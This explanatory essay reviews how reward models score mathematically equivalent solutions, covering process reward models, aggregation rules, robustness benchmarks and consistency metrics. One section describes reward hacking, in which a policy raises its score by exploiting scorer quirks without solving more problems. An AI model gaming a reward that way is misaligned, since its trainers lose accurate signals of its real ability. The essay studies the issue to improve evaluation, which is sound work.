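# Do reward models score equivalent solutions to the same mathematical problem alike?

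## How mathematical solutions are scored, and what makes two of them equivalent

A reward model is a program, usually a trained language model, that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score, higher for better solutions. In mathematics, the score should reflect correctness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for these scores: selecting good examples for fine-tuning a language model, providing the reward in reinforcement learning, and choosing among a deployed model's outputs. The same mathematics can be written in many ways, and a reward model may or may not score them alike.

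The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the user keeps the solution with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used this method on school-level word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used N up to 1,860 on harder problems, and its best scorer picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N selection. If a correct solution's phrasing lowers its score enough that a wrong solution ranks first, the user gets the wrong one.

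In reinforcement learning the scores change the model that writes the solutions, known as the policy. The policy writes solutions, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a standard objective for training against a learned reward model:

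maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the problem, y the solution, r the score, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, typically the policy before this training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

### A running example

Take the problem of adding up the integers from 1 to 20. The answer is 210.

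| Label | Solution |
| --- | --- |
| A | Pair 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on; each pair adds up to 21. Twenty numbers make ten pairs. So the sum is 10 × 21 = 210. |
| A1 | Match the smallest number with the largest, the next smallest with the next largest, and so on; every match totals 21. With twenty numbers there are ten matches. The total is therefore 10 × 21 = 210. |
| A2 | The same as A, with an extra step before the last one: as a check, the middle pair, 10 + 11, also gives 21. |
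| B | By the formula n(n + 1)/2 with n = 20, the sum is 20 × 21 / 2 = 210. |
| W | The same as A, except that each pair supposedly adds up to 20, so the sum is 10 × 20 = 200. |

A, A1, A2 and B are equivalent solutions because they are equally correct and differ only in wording, arrangement of steps or method. W is wrong, although its text is closer to A's text than B's is.

### Four kinds of scorer

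An outcome reward model receives the problem and the whole solution and returns one number. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer in solution x to problem q is correct. To train one, developers sample solutions from a policy and label each by whether its final answer matches the known answer. All four correct solutions above would get the label "correct", and so would a muddled one such as "ten pairs of 20 make 200, and the 10 in the middle makes 210", because its final answer is also right.

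Papers disagree somewhat on how often solutions reach the right answer through flawed steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people annotate solutions with right answers and found flawed steps in a substantial share, more on harder problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the mismatch is extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each solution with a reference. The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the gap, and a model grader may also miss flaws that a person would catch.

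A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step, so Solution A gets three. In the same notation, p_t = PRM([q, x_1:t−1], x_t), where the inputs are the problem, the previous steps and the current step, and p_t is the probability that the current step is correct. The training labels can come from people, and Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 such labels covering 75,000 solutions. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step (eight times in the work of Zhang and colleagues) and derives the label from how many attempts reach the right answer. These labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step rather than whether the step is correct, and a capable model can reach the right answer even after an incorrect step.

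A judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. It receives the problem, the solution and sometimes a reference solution or marking scheme, and it returns text with a verdict or a mark. The instructions vary a good deal, and they affect how accurately a judge grades. The mathematics prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 on the final answer alone. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models the same olympiad proofs under three grading prompts. A strict step-by-step prompt pushed the models towards rejecting correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went beyond prompting and trained a language model to mark whole proofs 1, 0.5 or 0. They then used its marks as the reward for training a proof writer.

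An answer checker ignores the reasoning. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes how the program extracts the final answer from the text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The checker usually outputs 1 or 0. A and B can get different results only if they write 210 differently or put it where the program fails to find it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5π and 90° as an example of equal angles, written in different notation, that hand-written rules fail to match.

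### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step, but choosing between solutions requires one score per solution. The common rules take the last step's score, the minimum, the mean or the product. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Using the minimum assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

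The table applies the rules to invented scores. The PRM gives fairly high scores to every step in A, a lower score to the redundant check in A2, and a low score to W's first step, which makes a false claim.

| Rule | A (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) | A2 (0.95, 0.95, 0.80, 0.95) | W (0.20, 0.95, 0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
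| Last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product penalizes A2 most, and it would lower A2's score even if the check scored 0.95 like the other steps, because a fourth factor below 1 always reduces the result (here to 0.81). Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this slight bias against solutions with more steps. The last-step rule treats A and A2 alike but also fails to separate either from W, since "10 × 20 = 200" is correct arithmetic. That failure depends on what the step scores mean. In a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score estimates whether the whole solution succeeds, so W's last score ought to be low. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that selecting solutions by the last score worked better than using the product or minimum for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and worse for PRMs with labels from people or from a judge.

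A2's extra step also raises the question of how to score a step that is correct but useless. Lightman and colleagues told their annotators to label a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify but made no progress towards the solution. When scoring, they could count neutral steps as good or as bad. Using the product and counting neutral steps as good gave the 78.2% above. The other three combinations, which used either the minimum or the product with neutral steps counted as bad, or the minimum with them counted as good, gave between 77.4% and 77.8%. The choice barely changed accuracy, but it directly affects whether A2 ranks below A.

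Other comparisons of the rules show the same pattern. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score and the product came within about a percentage point of each other on average. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

Two scoring rules can be similarly accurate yet select different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) kept the candidate solutions and step scores fixed but replaced the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which removes the effect of length by taking the k-th root of the product for k steps. With a PRM from the Qwen team, both rules picked a right answer on 447 of 500 school-level problems, but they picked different solutions on 121 of them. On MATH-500, the rules picked 372 and 369 right answers, and their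 solutions differed on 216 problems. Zheng also took one solution per problem, deleted a step, and put the edited copy among the 32 candidates. Across seven scorers and two problem sets, this changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The direction is expected, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1 and so raises the product, but the size of the difference varied a lot and was small for the Qwen model.

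### Four grades of equivalence

The mildest differences between equivalent solutions are in layout and notation. Writing 10 · 21 for 10 × 21, adding a line break, or ending with "210." instead of "210" changes no mathematical claim, so any change in the score comes from typography.

Two solutions can also differ only in wording. A1 makes the same claims as A in the same order, but uses "match" instead of "pair" and "totals" instead of "adds up to". A reader who accepts A has no mathematical grounds for rejecting A1. However, careless rewording can alter a claim, which changes of notation rarely do.

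A change in arrangement alters the list of steps itself. A2 adds a true statement that no other step depends on. One could also split a step of A in two, or count the pairs before finding the sum of each, since neither step uses the other. The multiplication has to come after both because it uses their results. A rearrangement therefore preserves correctness only if every step still comes after whatever it relies on. Zheng makes a related distinction between "inert" steps, which can be deleted without breaking the derivation, and "necessary" steps, whose removal leaves a gap.

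The broadest kind of equivalence is between solutions that use different methods. Solutions A and B solve the same problem and reach the same answer, but have hardly any text in common. They should still score alike, because both methods are valid and the problem did not prescribe one. If the problem had said "without using a formula", B would fail and the two would no longer be equivalent.

The borders between these grades are not sharp. Pairing is the usual proof of n(n + 1)/2, so one could call B a compressed version of A. Logicians have long faced a version of this problem in deciding when two proofs are the same. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* sets out the two trivial answers, that proofs are the same whenever they prove the same formula, or only when their texts are identical. Proposals in between include ignoring the order of steps, which *Proof identity for mere mortals*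 (2014) lists as an option, and comparing normal forms. A normal form is what remains of a formal proof after mechanically removing its detours.

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tried the normal-form test on formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof and a version that goes through a separate lemma reduced to the same normal form, but a version that only spelled out one step in more detail did not. When Nikolaou repeated the test in the proof assistant Lean, differently written versions of one argument never had equal normal forms. Nikolaou therefore measures the distance between proofs instead of classifying them as the same or different. For scoring, it is enough that A and B are both correct, whether or not they are the same proof.

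It may still be reasonable for equivalent solutions to receive different scores. If hesitant or rambling solutions in the training data were wrong more often, a scorer that cannot fully check the mathematics may judge correctness better by considering style, even though it will give some correct solutions lower scores for rambling. This helps only as far as style predicts correctness, and a policy under training can change its style without changing its mathematics.

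A stronger reason for unequal scores is that some scorers grade more than correctness. The rubric of Shao and colleagues gives 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details. Under it, a bare "10 × 21 = 210" could fairly score below A, and a strict grader might object to "and so on" or want B to prove its formula. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs the judge not to deduct marks solely for reordered steps, different lemmas or a different valid method. This is compatible with deducting marks for missing justification. The case for equal scores is strongest when both solutions justify their claims to the same degree. If an edit makes a solution terser, less clear or less rigorous, a lower score may be correct under the rubric.

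### Consistency, accuracy and sensitivity

Consistency means giving equivalent solutions the same score, or at least the same rank against a rival solution. Accuracy means giving correct solutions high scores and incorrect ones low scores. Sensitivity means lowering the score when an edit introduces an error, as in the change from A to W.

A scorer that gives every solution 0.5 is consistent but useless, because it cannot distinguish A from W. Suppose another scorer gives A 0.9, A1 0.6 and W 0.2. With a pass mark of 0.5, it grades all three correctly, and it reacts strongly to the error in W, but it is inconsistent because it scores A and A1 differently. This does no harm when A and A1 are compared with W, since both score higher, but a more persuasive wrong solution that scored 0.7 would rank above A1, though still below A.

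Naik and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy and its self-consistency, meaning how often its three verdicts on the same proof all agreed. The smaller open models trailed the frontier models by at most about 10% in accuracy but by up to 25% in self-consistency. Self-consistency is a more basic requirement than treating A and A1 alike, because the text does not change between verdicts. A judge that lacks it will also sometimes give A and A1 different verdicts, even if the rewording has no effect.

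Inconsistent scoring becomes a training problem through reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by producing features the scorer favours, without solving more problems. A policy that learned only to write A where it used to write A1 would be an example. Training rewards the same small preference repeatedly, so a slight gap in scores can change what the policy writes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a stricter formal test, under which a score is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true objective. A scorer that gives every solution the same score, such as the one that always returns 0.5, is unhackable by this test because it never ranks one policy above another.

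## Writing equivalent solutions and checking that they are equivalent

To test consistency, the tester edits an existing solution in a way that should not change its correctness, checks that it did not, and gives both versions to the scorer. The score change ΔR is the edited solution's score minus the original's. If Solution A from the running example scores 0.9 and the reworded A1 scores 0.6, ΔR is −0.3, even though the mathematics is the same.

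The tester doesn't need to know what score A deserves, only that A1 deserves the same one. Software engineers use this method, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they cannot state in advance. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as checking relations between outputs on related inputs. The test is valid only if the edit keeps the two solutions equivalent. If A1 contained an error that A did not, the 0.3 drop in score would be justified.

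### Which solutions to edit

Three benchmarks have applied edits like these to reward models, each starting from different material. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. They applied 28 edits across chat, safety, code and mathematics, and recorded whether the reward model still ranked the preferred response first. They usually edited both responses, because few edits are perfectly neutral. For example, a response wrapped in quotation marks is arguably worse written, so a slightly lower score may be fair, but wrapping both responses should not change their order.

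*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) built PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4o edited the solutions in eight ways, four meant to preserve the reasoning and four meant to damage it.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) generated their own solutions for *EST-PRM*. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five for each of 1,000 problems and then put an error into half of the 5,000. They used an answer checker to label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and applied the edits to both correct and incorrect solutions.

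Including wrong solutions matters because a correct solution that already scores 0.98 can gain at most 0.02, so an edit that raises scores will barely change its score. A wrong solution with a low score can gain much more, and that gain could push it past a correct solution in best-of-N selection.

### The families of edit

The table applies each family of edit to Solution A. The wording is invented for illustration.

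| Edit | Part of Solution A after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed template (spaces around punctuation) | So the sum is 10 × 21 = 210 . |
| Swapped answer format | The 210 moves from a box to a line under the heading "Answer" |
| Paraphrase | Match the smallest number with the largest, and so on; every match totals 21. |
| Back-translation | Join 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on; each couple sums to 21. |
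| Longer wording | Next, we can see that the twenty numbers that we have make ten pairs in total. |
| Shorter wording | 20 numbers, 10 pairs. |
| Reordering within a step | Each pair adds up to 21: 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on. |
| Reordering whole steps | Twenty numbers make ten pairs. Pair 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on; each pair adds up to 21. |
| Inserted restatement | To summarise the progress so far: there are ten pairs, and each adds up to 21. |
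| Confidence words | Clearly, twenty numbers make ten pairs. |

Fixed templates can produce equivalent solutions without a language model. Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, added spaces around punctuation, appended a random Twitter handle or web address, or appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" five times. By design, these changes preserve the meaning entirely or almost entirely, though adding spaces around every punctuation mark, applied literally, would turn 3.5 into "3 . 5". Some of their templates change the prompt instead of the response, for example by pasting the preferred response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Those templates test whether a model is easily distracted, not whether it scores equivalent solutions alike.

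In RewardBench, every preferred mathematical response gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one gives it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore rank all these pairs correctly from the format alone. In the template most relevant to mathematics, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. Unlike the quotation marks, this edit changes the two responses in a pair differently, but neither format is more correct than the other.

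They paraphrased the text by asking Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reword it without changing its meaning, and back-translated it by running it from English to Spanish and back five times. It is unclear how relevant either edit is to mathematics, because their list of edits excludes mathematics and code from both, but their results include a paraphrase figure for the Reasoning category, which consists of only those two subjects. Tiwari and colleagues did reword mathematics, one step at a time. In their example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together", and the equation 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 does not change.

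Tiwari and colleagues also made steps longer and shorter. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in PRMs, models a step's score as depending on both its correctness and its length, with length raising the score whatever the quality of the reasoning. These effects are hard to separate in ordinary data because the same step determines both correctness and length. Padding can separate them if it is done carefully enough to change only the step's length.

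Solutions can be reordered within a step or by moving whole steps. Tiwari and colleagues reordered a step in which Josh starts with two apples and gets two more, so he has four. Their rewrite gives the total first and the reason afterwards. Shihab and colleagues moved whole steps. In their example, the steps a = 2 · 3 = 6 and b = 5 − 1 = 4 can be swapped, but a + b = 10 has to stay last.

Their program tracks variables and definitions to find which steps can move, and it doesn't allow a step that defines x to be moved after a step that uses x. This works well on the example, but it is less clear that it works as well on solutions written in words. Solution A names no variables, so a program that looked only for variables would allow "So the sum is 10 × 21" to be moved from the end.

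The choice among the permitted orders is also unusual. One strategy reverses the steps as far as the dependencies allow. The other two move whichever movable step the PRM itself scored highest to the front or the back. Two PRMs can therefore receive different rearrangements of the same solution, which makes a comparison between them slightly harder to interpret.

For restatements, Shihab and colleagues inserted steps that begin with one of a few openings, such as "Let me restate what we have so far", and then paraphrase earlier work. Whether the result is equivalent to the original depends on what the scorer is for. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well PRMs find faulty steps, counts a redundant step as a fault even when deleting it would not affect correctness. A PRM that lowers its score for a restatement would do well on that part of PRMBench but look inconsistent in EST-PRM. Both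 tests are reasonable, but a developer has to decide whether the score should measure only correctness or also conciseness.

Adding confidence words can change what a solution claims, even though it looks like the most harmless edit. Shihab and colleagues put a phrase in front of every step, drawn at random from seven, including "Clearly", "Obviously", "By definition" and "Without loss of generality". The first two add no content, but the last two do, at least to a mathematician. "Without loss of generality" means that the remaining cases follow from the one treated. It would be nonsense in front of "each pair adds up to 21", and a strict grader could fairly object.

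None of these edits turns Solution A into Solution B. An editing program can reword a solution or reorder its steps, but someone has to write or collect a solution that uses a different method. PRMBench has a category for such solutions, multi-solution consistency, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarizes as consistency across different solution paths to the same problem.

### How the benchmarks checked their edits

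Shihab and colleagues ran the most careful check of the three. Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing each examined the same 500 edited solutions, without knowing the PRM's scores or the intended type of edit. They judged whether the final answer was unchanged and whether the reasoning was still valid, for instance whether a reordered solution used a variable before defining it. A majority vote settled disagreements. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

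| Edit | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted restatements | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confidence words | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

About one reordering in nine was invalid. Shihab and colleagues attribute this partly to solutions with tight dependencies, which allow few valid orders. But a program that tracked dependencies correctly would leave a solution unchanged if no other order was valid, so it seems more likely that the program missed some dependencies. The 94.1% figure is also surprising, because the paper describes the final answer as preserved by construction.

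The larger problem is that invalid edits probably remain among the solutions that nobody examined. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid edits that the annotators found and the outputs that their software could not parse, which left 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions. But if the 500 examined were split evenly among the three edits, the annotators would have found only about 27 invalid ones, including about 19 reorderings. At the same rate, roughly 500 invalid reorderings would remain among the unexamined solutions. A PRM should lower its score for a correct solution that reordering has made incoherent, yet the benchmark still labels the solution correct because its final answer has not changed. So part of the apparent sensitivity to order in EST-PRM probably comes from invalid reorderings. Shihab and colleagues list the small size of the human check among their limitations.

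Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check every edit to confirm that the mathematical operations and results were identical, that the logic led to the same conclusion, and that only surface language had changed. They discarded any pair that failed. People then reviewed pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5 in either direction and discarded those with a confounding factor. GPT-4o's three checks suit mathematics, but it also wrote the edits, and a model that misses a lost condition when it rewrites a step may miss it again when it compares the two versions.

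Wu and colleagues checked their back-translations mainly with a similarity threshold. A separate model turned the original and the back-translation into vectors, and the program tried again if their cosine similarity was below 0.7. This catches a translation that changes the subject, but it would be a poor safeguard for mathematics, since W shares nearly all its words with A and would almost certainly pass. For paraphrases, they report only small-scale manual checks and acknowledge that these don't strictly guarantee equivalence.

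Two other studies measured how often machine paraphrase goes wrong. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, had GPT-4.1 reword responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. They read 40 of the results and judged 39 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the full set of 400. These figures are encouraging, but there are three reasons not to carry them over to mathematics:

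- The responses came from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat data.
- One failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%.
- The single failure came from a prompt with one correct answer, such as the name of a particular country, where different words meant a different answer. Most mathematical problems are like that.

GPT-5 mini was also asked only whether two responses had similar meaning, and a lenient reader might accept A and W as paraphrases by that standard.

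The figures for mathematics are somewhat worse. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 reasoning traces from each of three domains with their paraphrases. GPT-5.1 judged 98% of the pairs equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Inspection of the pairs it rejected suggested that the science traces were more formulaic, while paraphrasing occasionally lost or changed a nuance in the intricate arguments of mathematics and logic. Even seven invalid pairs in a hundred matter when the effect being tested is small.

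### Paraphrases that repair or break a step

If a paraphrase introduces an error into a solution, a reward model that correctly scores it lower will appear inconsistent. The same happens if the original solution has a gap and the paraphrasing model fills it in, because the score should then rise.

Language models tend to tidy what they rewrite, so it is easy to overlook when they correct a mistake. In Tiwari and colleagues' example of longer wording, the original step divides both sides of 8x = 12 by 4 and concludes that x = 3, when the correct result is 2x = 3. The longer version keeps the mistake, so the pair is still a fair test. If the rewrite had corrected it, the resulting jump in score would have looked like a preference for long steps.

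*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) offers some evidence that repaired solutions tend to receive higher rewards. GPT-5.2 compared 3,543 pairs of mathematical solutions and rated, on a five-point scale, how well each candidate preserved the content of a small model's original, including its variable definitions, intermediate equations and false starts. Solutions that had mainly been matched to the small model's style preserved the most content (4.77) and received the lowest average reward-model score (1.37). Solutions from a stronger model that was free to repair, reorganize and polish preserved the least content (3.91) and received the highest average score (1.88). These results do not show whether the repairs or the polish raised the scores, which makes it hard to use such rewrites to test consistency.

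One safeguard is to forbid repair in the prompt. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the MathArena evaluation platform, includes a prompt for restyling proofs to test whether graders are biased by style. The prompt tells the model to keep the mathematical content exactly the same and add no claims or reasoning, and it includes the warning "It is never your job to judge correctness or fix the proof." This is a good instruction, but it can conflict with one of the requested styles, which calls for accurate, precise and formal language, because making a vague step precise often means deciding what the step should have been.

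Lengthening a solution has a similar problem, because it can add justification. For example, "Twenty numbers make ten pairs" could become "each pair uses two numbers, so twenty numbers make ten pairs". Under a rubric that deducts marks for missing details, the longer version deserves a higher mark.

### Text unlike the scorer's training data

A scorer may change its score just because the edited text looks strange. Few solutions in any training set end with "and true is true" repeated five times, or have ten quotation marks at each end. A drop in score is still an inconsistency by definition, but it is weak evidence of how the scorer would score two ordinary solutions that are worded differently.

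How much an odd edit's effect on the score matters depends on how the scorer is used. In best-of-N selection, if the language model that writes the candidates never produces ten quotation marks in a row, their effect on the score will never cause a correct solution to be passed over. In reinforcement learning, the policy can drift towards odd text if it scores well, so an edit that raises scores is worth taking seriously even if nobody would write that way today. An odd edit that only lowers scores is less worrying, because training would steer the policy away from it.

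Machine paraphrases read more naturally but have a subtler version of the same problem. When GPT-4o rewords a solution, the result is partly in GPT-4o's style. If the scorer's training data came mostly from another family of models, the paraphrase changes the apparent author as well as the wording. Using several paraphrasing models would help separate the effects of these two changes.

### Reviewing only the large score changes

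Tiwari and colleagues sent a pair to a person for checking only when the score changed by more than 0.5. This rule saves a lot of labour, but it also makes the choice of which pairs to recheck depend on the outcome of the test.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 reworded pairs are broken. The score changes by more than 0.5 on 30 of the broken pairs and on 20 of the 950 valid ones.

| Review | Pairs kept | Large changes among them |
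| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| Every pair, without mistakes | 950 | 20 (2.1%) |
| Large changes only, without mistakes | 970 | 20 (2.1%) |
| Large changes only, and reviewers also discard half of the valid pairs as doubtful | 960 | 10 (1.0%) |

With perfect reviewers, the shortcut hardly alters this percentage, even though the 20 broken pairs with small score changes stay in the data and count as evidence of consistency when the scorer in fact missed an error. Most of the distortion comes from judgement calls. A reviewer who sees a large score change has a reason to look for something wrong with the pair, and can usually find something in mathematical prose, but nobody examines the other pairs with the same suspicion. In the last row, this halves the scorer's apparent rate of large changes.

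The reported changes in PRM-BiasBench were below 0.1 for the vast majority of rewordings, so people can have reviewed only a small fraction of the pairs that remain. There is no sign that the reviewers were careless. The rule cannot have produced all those small changes, but it could have removed some of the rare large ones, which are the most likely to change which solution scores highest. The blind sample in EST-PRM avoids this bias because the annotators did not know the scores. That sample was small, so a larger version would be the obvious design to copy.

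### Control edits

A control edit resembles the edit under test but lacks the ingredient that is supposed to matter. Shihab and colleagues used two.

The first was neutral filler, which tested whether any added text would disturb a PRM, since inserting a restatement also adds text. They measured how far each edit weakened the correlation between correctness and the scores of Math-Shepherd, a PRM with 7 billion parameters. Filler lowered the correlation by 0.012 and restatements lowered it by 0.128, about ten times as much, so extra text alone does not explain the effect of restatements. The comparison is fairest if the filler formed its own steps, because a new step adds a term to the average of the step scores and extra words in an existing step do not.

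Confidence words such as "clearly" and "obviously" lowered the correlation by 0.011, no more than the filler control did, so there is no reason to think that Math-Shepherd responded to the confidence they express. The filler effect is small, and Shihab and colleagues call it statistically insignificant, although the interval they give for it (0.007 to 0.017) excludes zero.

The second control was random reordering, which ignores the dependencies between steps. In Solution A, it might put "So the sum is 10 × 21 = 210" before the sentences that establish the 10 and the 21. A PRM that follows the argument should lower its score for this but keep it the same when two independent steps are swapped. A PRM whose score changes equally in both cases is probably responding to the position of the steps. This comparison would be the most useful one for interpreting the reordering results, but Shihab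 and colleagues describe the control without reporting its results.

Wu and colleagues controlled for familiarity. One of their templates encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places and is common enough online for language models to have learned it. They repeated the test with Rot-2, which shifts each letter two places and is much rarer. The two ciphers are equally simple, so a larger loss of accuracy under Rot-2 would suggest that unfamiliar text was the cause.

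### Edits that introduce errors

A scorer that gives every solution 0.5 would pass every test described so far. A small ΔR under rewording is therefore reassuring only if the scorer gives a lower score when an edit of similar size makes the solution wrong.

The four damaging edits in PRM-BiasBench serve this purpose. Question shuffling pairs a solution with an unrelated problem, so that a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work appears under a question about the length of a red rope. Numerical perturbation keeps the problem but changes its numbers. For example, Jeff's work is now 8 miles away instead of 3, but the solution still uses 3. Both edits leave the text of the solution untouched, so clumsy rewriting cannot affect the score. If the running example asked for the sum up to 30, Solution A would be wrong, and a scorer that still gave it 0.9 could not have been comparing it with the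 problem.

How a scorer should respond to the other two edits is less clear. Reasoning hallucination inserts an unjustified assumption into a step, such as "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". If the later steps never use the assumption, the argument could still be considered sound despite the flaw. Question removal deletes the problem. The solution has not become wrong, but the scorer no longer has a problem to check it against, and it is debatable whether the score should fall to zero or only become less certain.

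Shihab and colleagues inserted errors into the solution itself. They prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct to change one step near the middle, make the later steps follow from the mistake so that the final answer was wrong, and preserve the original style. Without the style requirement, a PRM could recognize the damaged solutions by their awkward prose. The researchers read 200 of the damaged solutions and found that 98% kept the style and all reached a wrong answer because of the inserted error. Such errors are also closer to those that occur in practice than a solution paired with an unrelated question.

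## Turning score differences into a measure of consistency

Each edited solution has two scores, one from before the edit and one from after. A benchmark has to reduce thousands of these pairs to a few figures, and the usual figures can lead to different conclusions about whether a scorer is consistent.

In this invented example, a scorer rates four solutions to the running problem and then a reworded version of each.

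| Solution | Original score | Reworded score | ΔR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| A2 (correct) | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| B (correct) | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| W (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 |

The four changes cancel, so the mean ΔR is exactly zero. Yet W started below all three correct solutions and now ranks above A.

The next table gives the common measures for these scores. S is the score of the original solution, S′ is the score of the edited one, and n is the number of solutions. Y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

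| Measure | Formula | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean change | (1/n) Σ (S′ − S) | 0 |
| Spread of changes | standard deviation of S′ − S | 0.11 |
| Preferences reversed | share of correct–wrong pairs whose order changes | 1 in 3 |
| Drop in ranking accuracy | share of pairs with the correct solution ahead, before minus after | 33 points |
| Inflation rate | share of solutions with S′ > 1.1 × S | 1 in 4 |
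| Correlation loss | ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y) | 0.95 (from 0.88 to −0.07) |

Tiwari and colleagues report the mean and spread. Wu and colleagues report the drop in ranking accuracy, and Shihab and colleagues report the mean, the inflation rate and the correlation loss.

### Mean and spread

The mean ΔR shows whether an edit raises the score on average, which matters most in training. But a mean near zero is weak evidence of consistency, because large increases and decreases can cancel out.

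The standard deviation reflects changes in both directions, but it can be the same for a scorer that is nearly always consistent but occasionally far off and one that is slightly unstable everywhere. If 990 of 1,000 scores stay the same and ten fall by 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.05. It is also 0.05 if half the scores rise by 0.05 and the other half fall by 0.05.

The harm from a given spread depends on how far apart the competing solutions' scores are. If each score changed independently by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, two solutions that started 0.02 apart would swap ranks 39% of the time, while two that started 0.20 apart would swap only 0.2% of the time.

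For a PRM, ΔR also depends on the rule for combining step scores. Shihab and colleagues average the step scores for every PRM. Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score for Skywork's PRM and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Both papers test the Qwen model, but their ΔR values for it are different quantities. If one of ten step scores falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the others stay at 0.9, the minimum falls by 0.4 and the mean by 0.04.

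### Why reWordBench compares ranks

Because few edits are perfectly neutral, Wu and colleagues usually edit both responses and compare ranks. They call a reward model consistent on a pair if the preferred response ranks first after the edit exactly when it did before:

1[S(preferred) > S(rejected)] = 1[S′(preferred) > S′(rejected)]

Here 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

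Ranks also avoid a problem of scale. Three of the ten reward models in their study take two responses together and pick one, instead of scoring each separately. Others return numbers outside the range 0 to 1, which Wu and colleagues converted with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), when they compared raw scores. The size of a converted change depends heavily on the starting score. A rise from 0 to 2 becomes a rise from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 8 to 10 becomes one of less than 0.001.

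Whether a scorer appears consistent can depend on whether we compare ranks or raw scores. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges' relative preferences were often consistent but their absolute ratings were not. Such a judge might be good enough for choosing between two solutions but unreliable for deciding whether a solution reaches a pass mark.

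The drop in ranking accuracy can understate how many preferences reverse, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. If b is the share of pairs that go from the right order to the wrong one, and c is the share that go the other way, then the share of preferences reversed is b + c, but accuracy drops by only b − c. With b at 10% and c at 8%, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points although 18% of the preferences have reversed.

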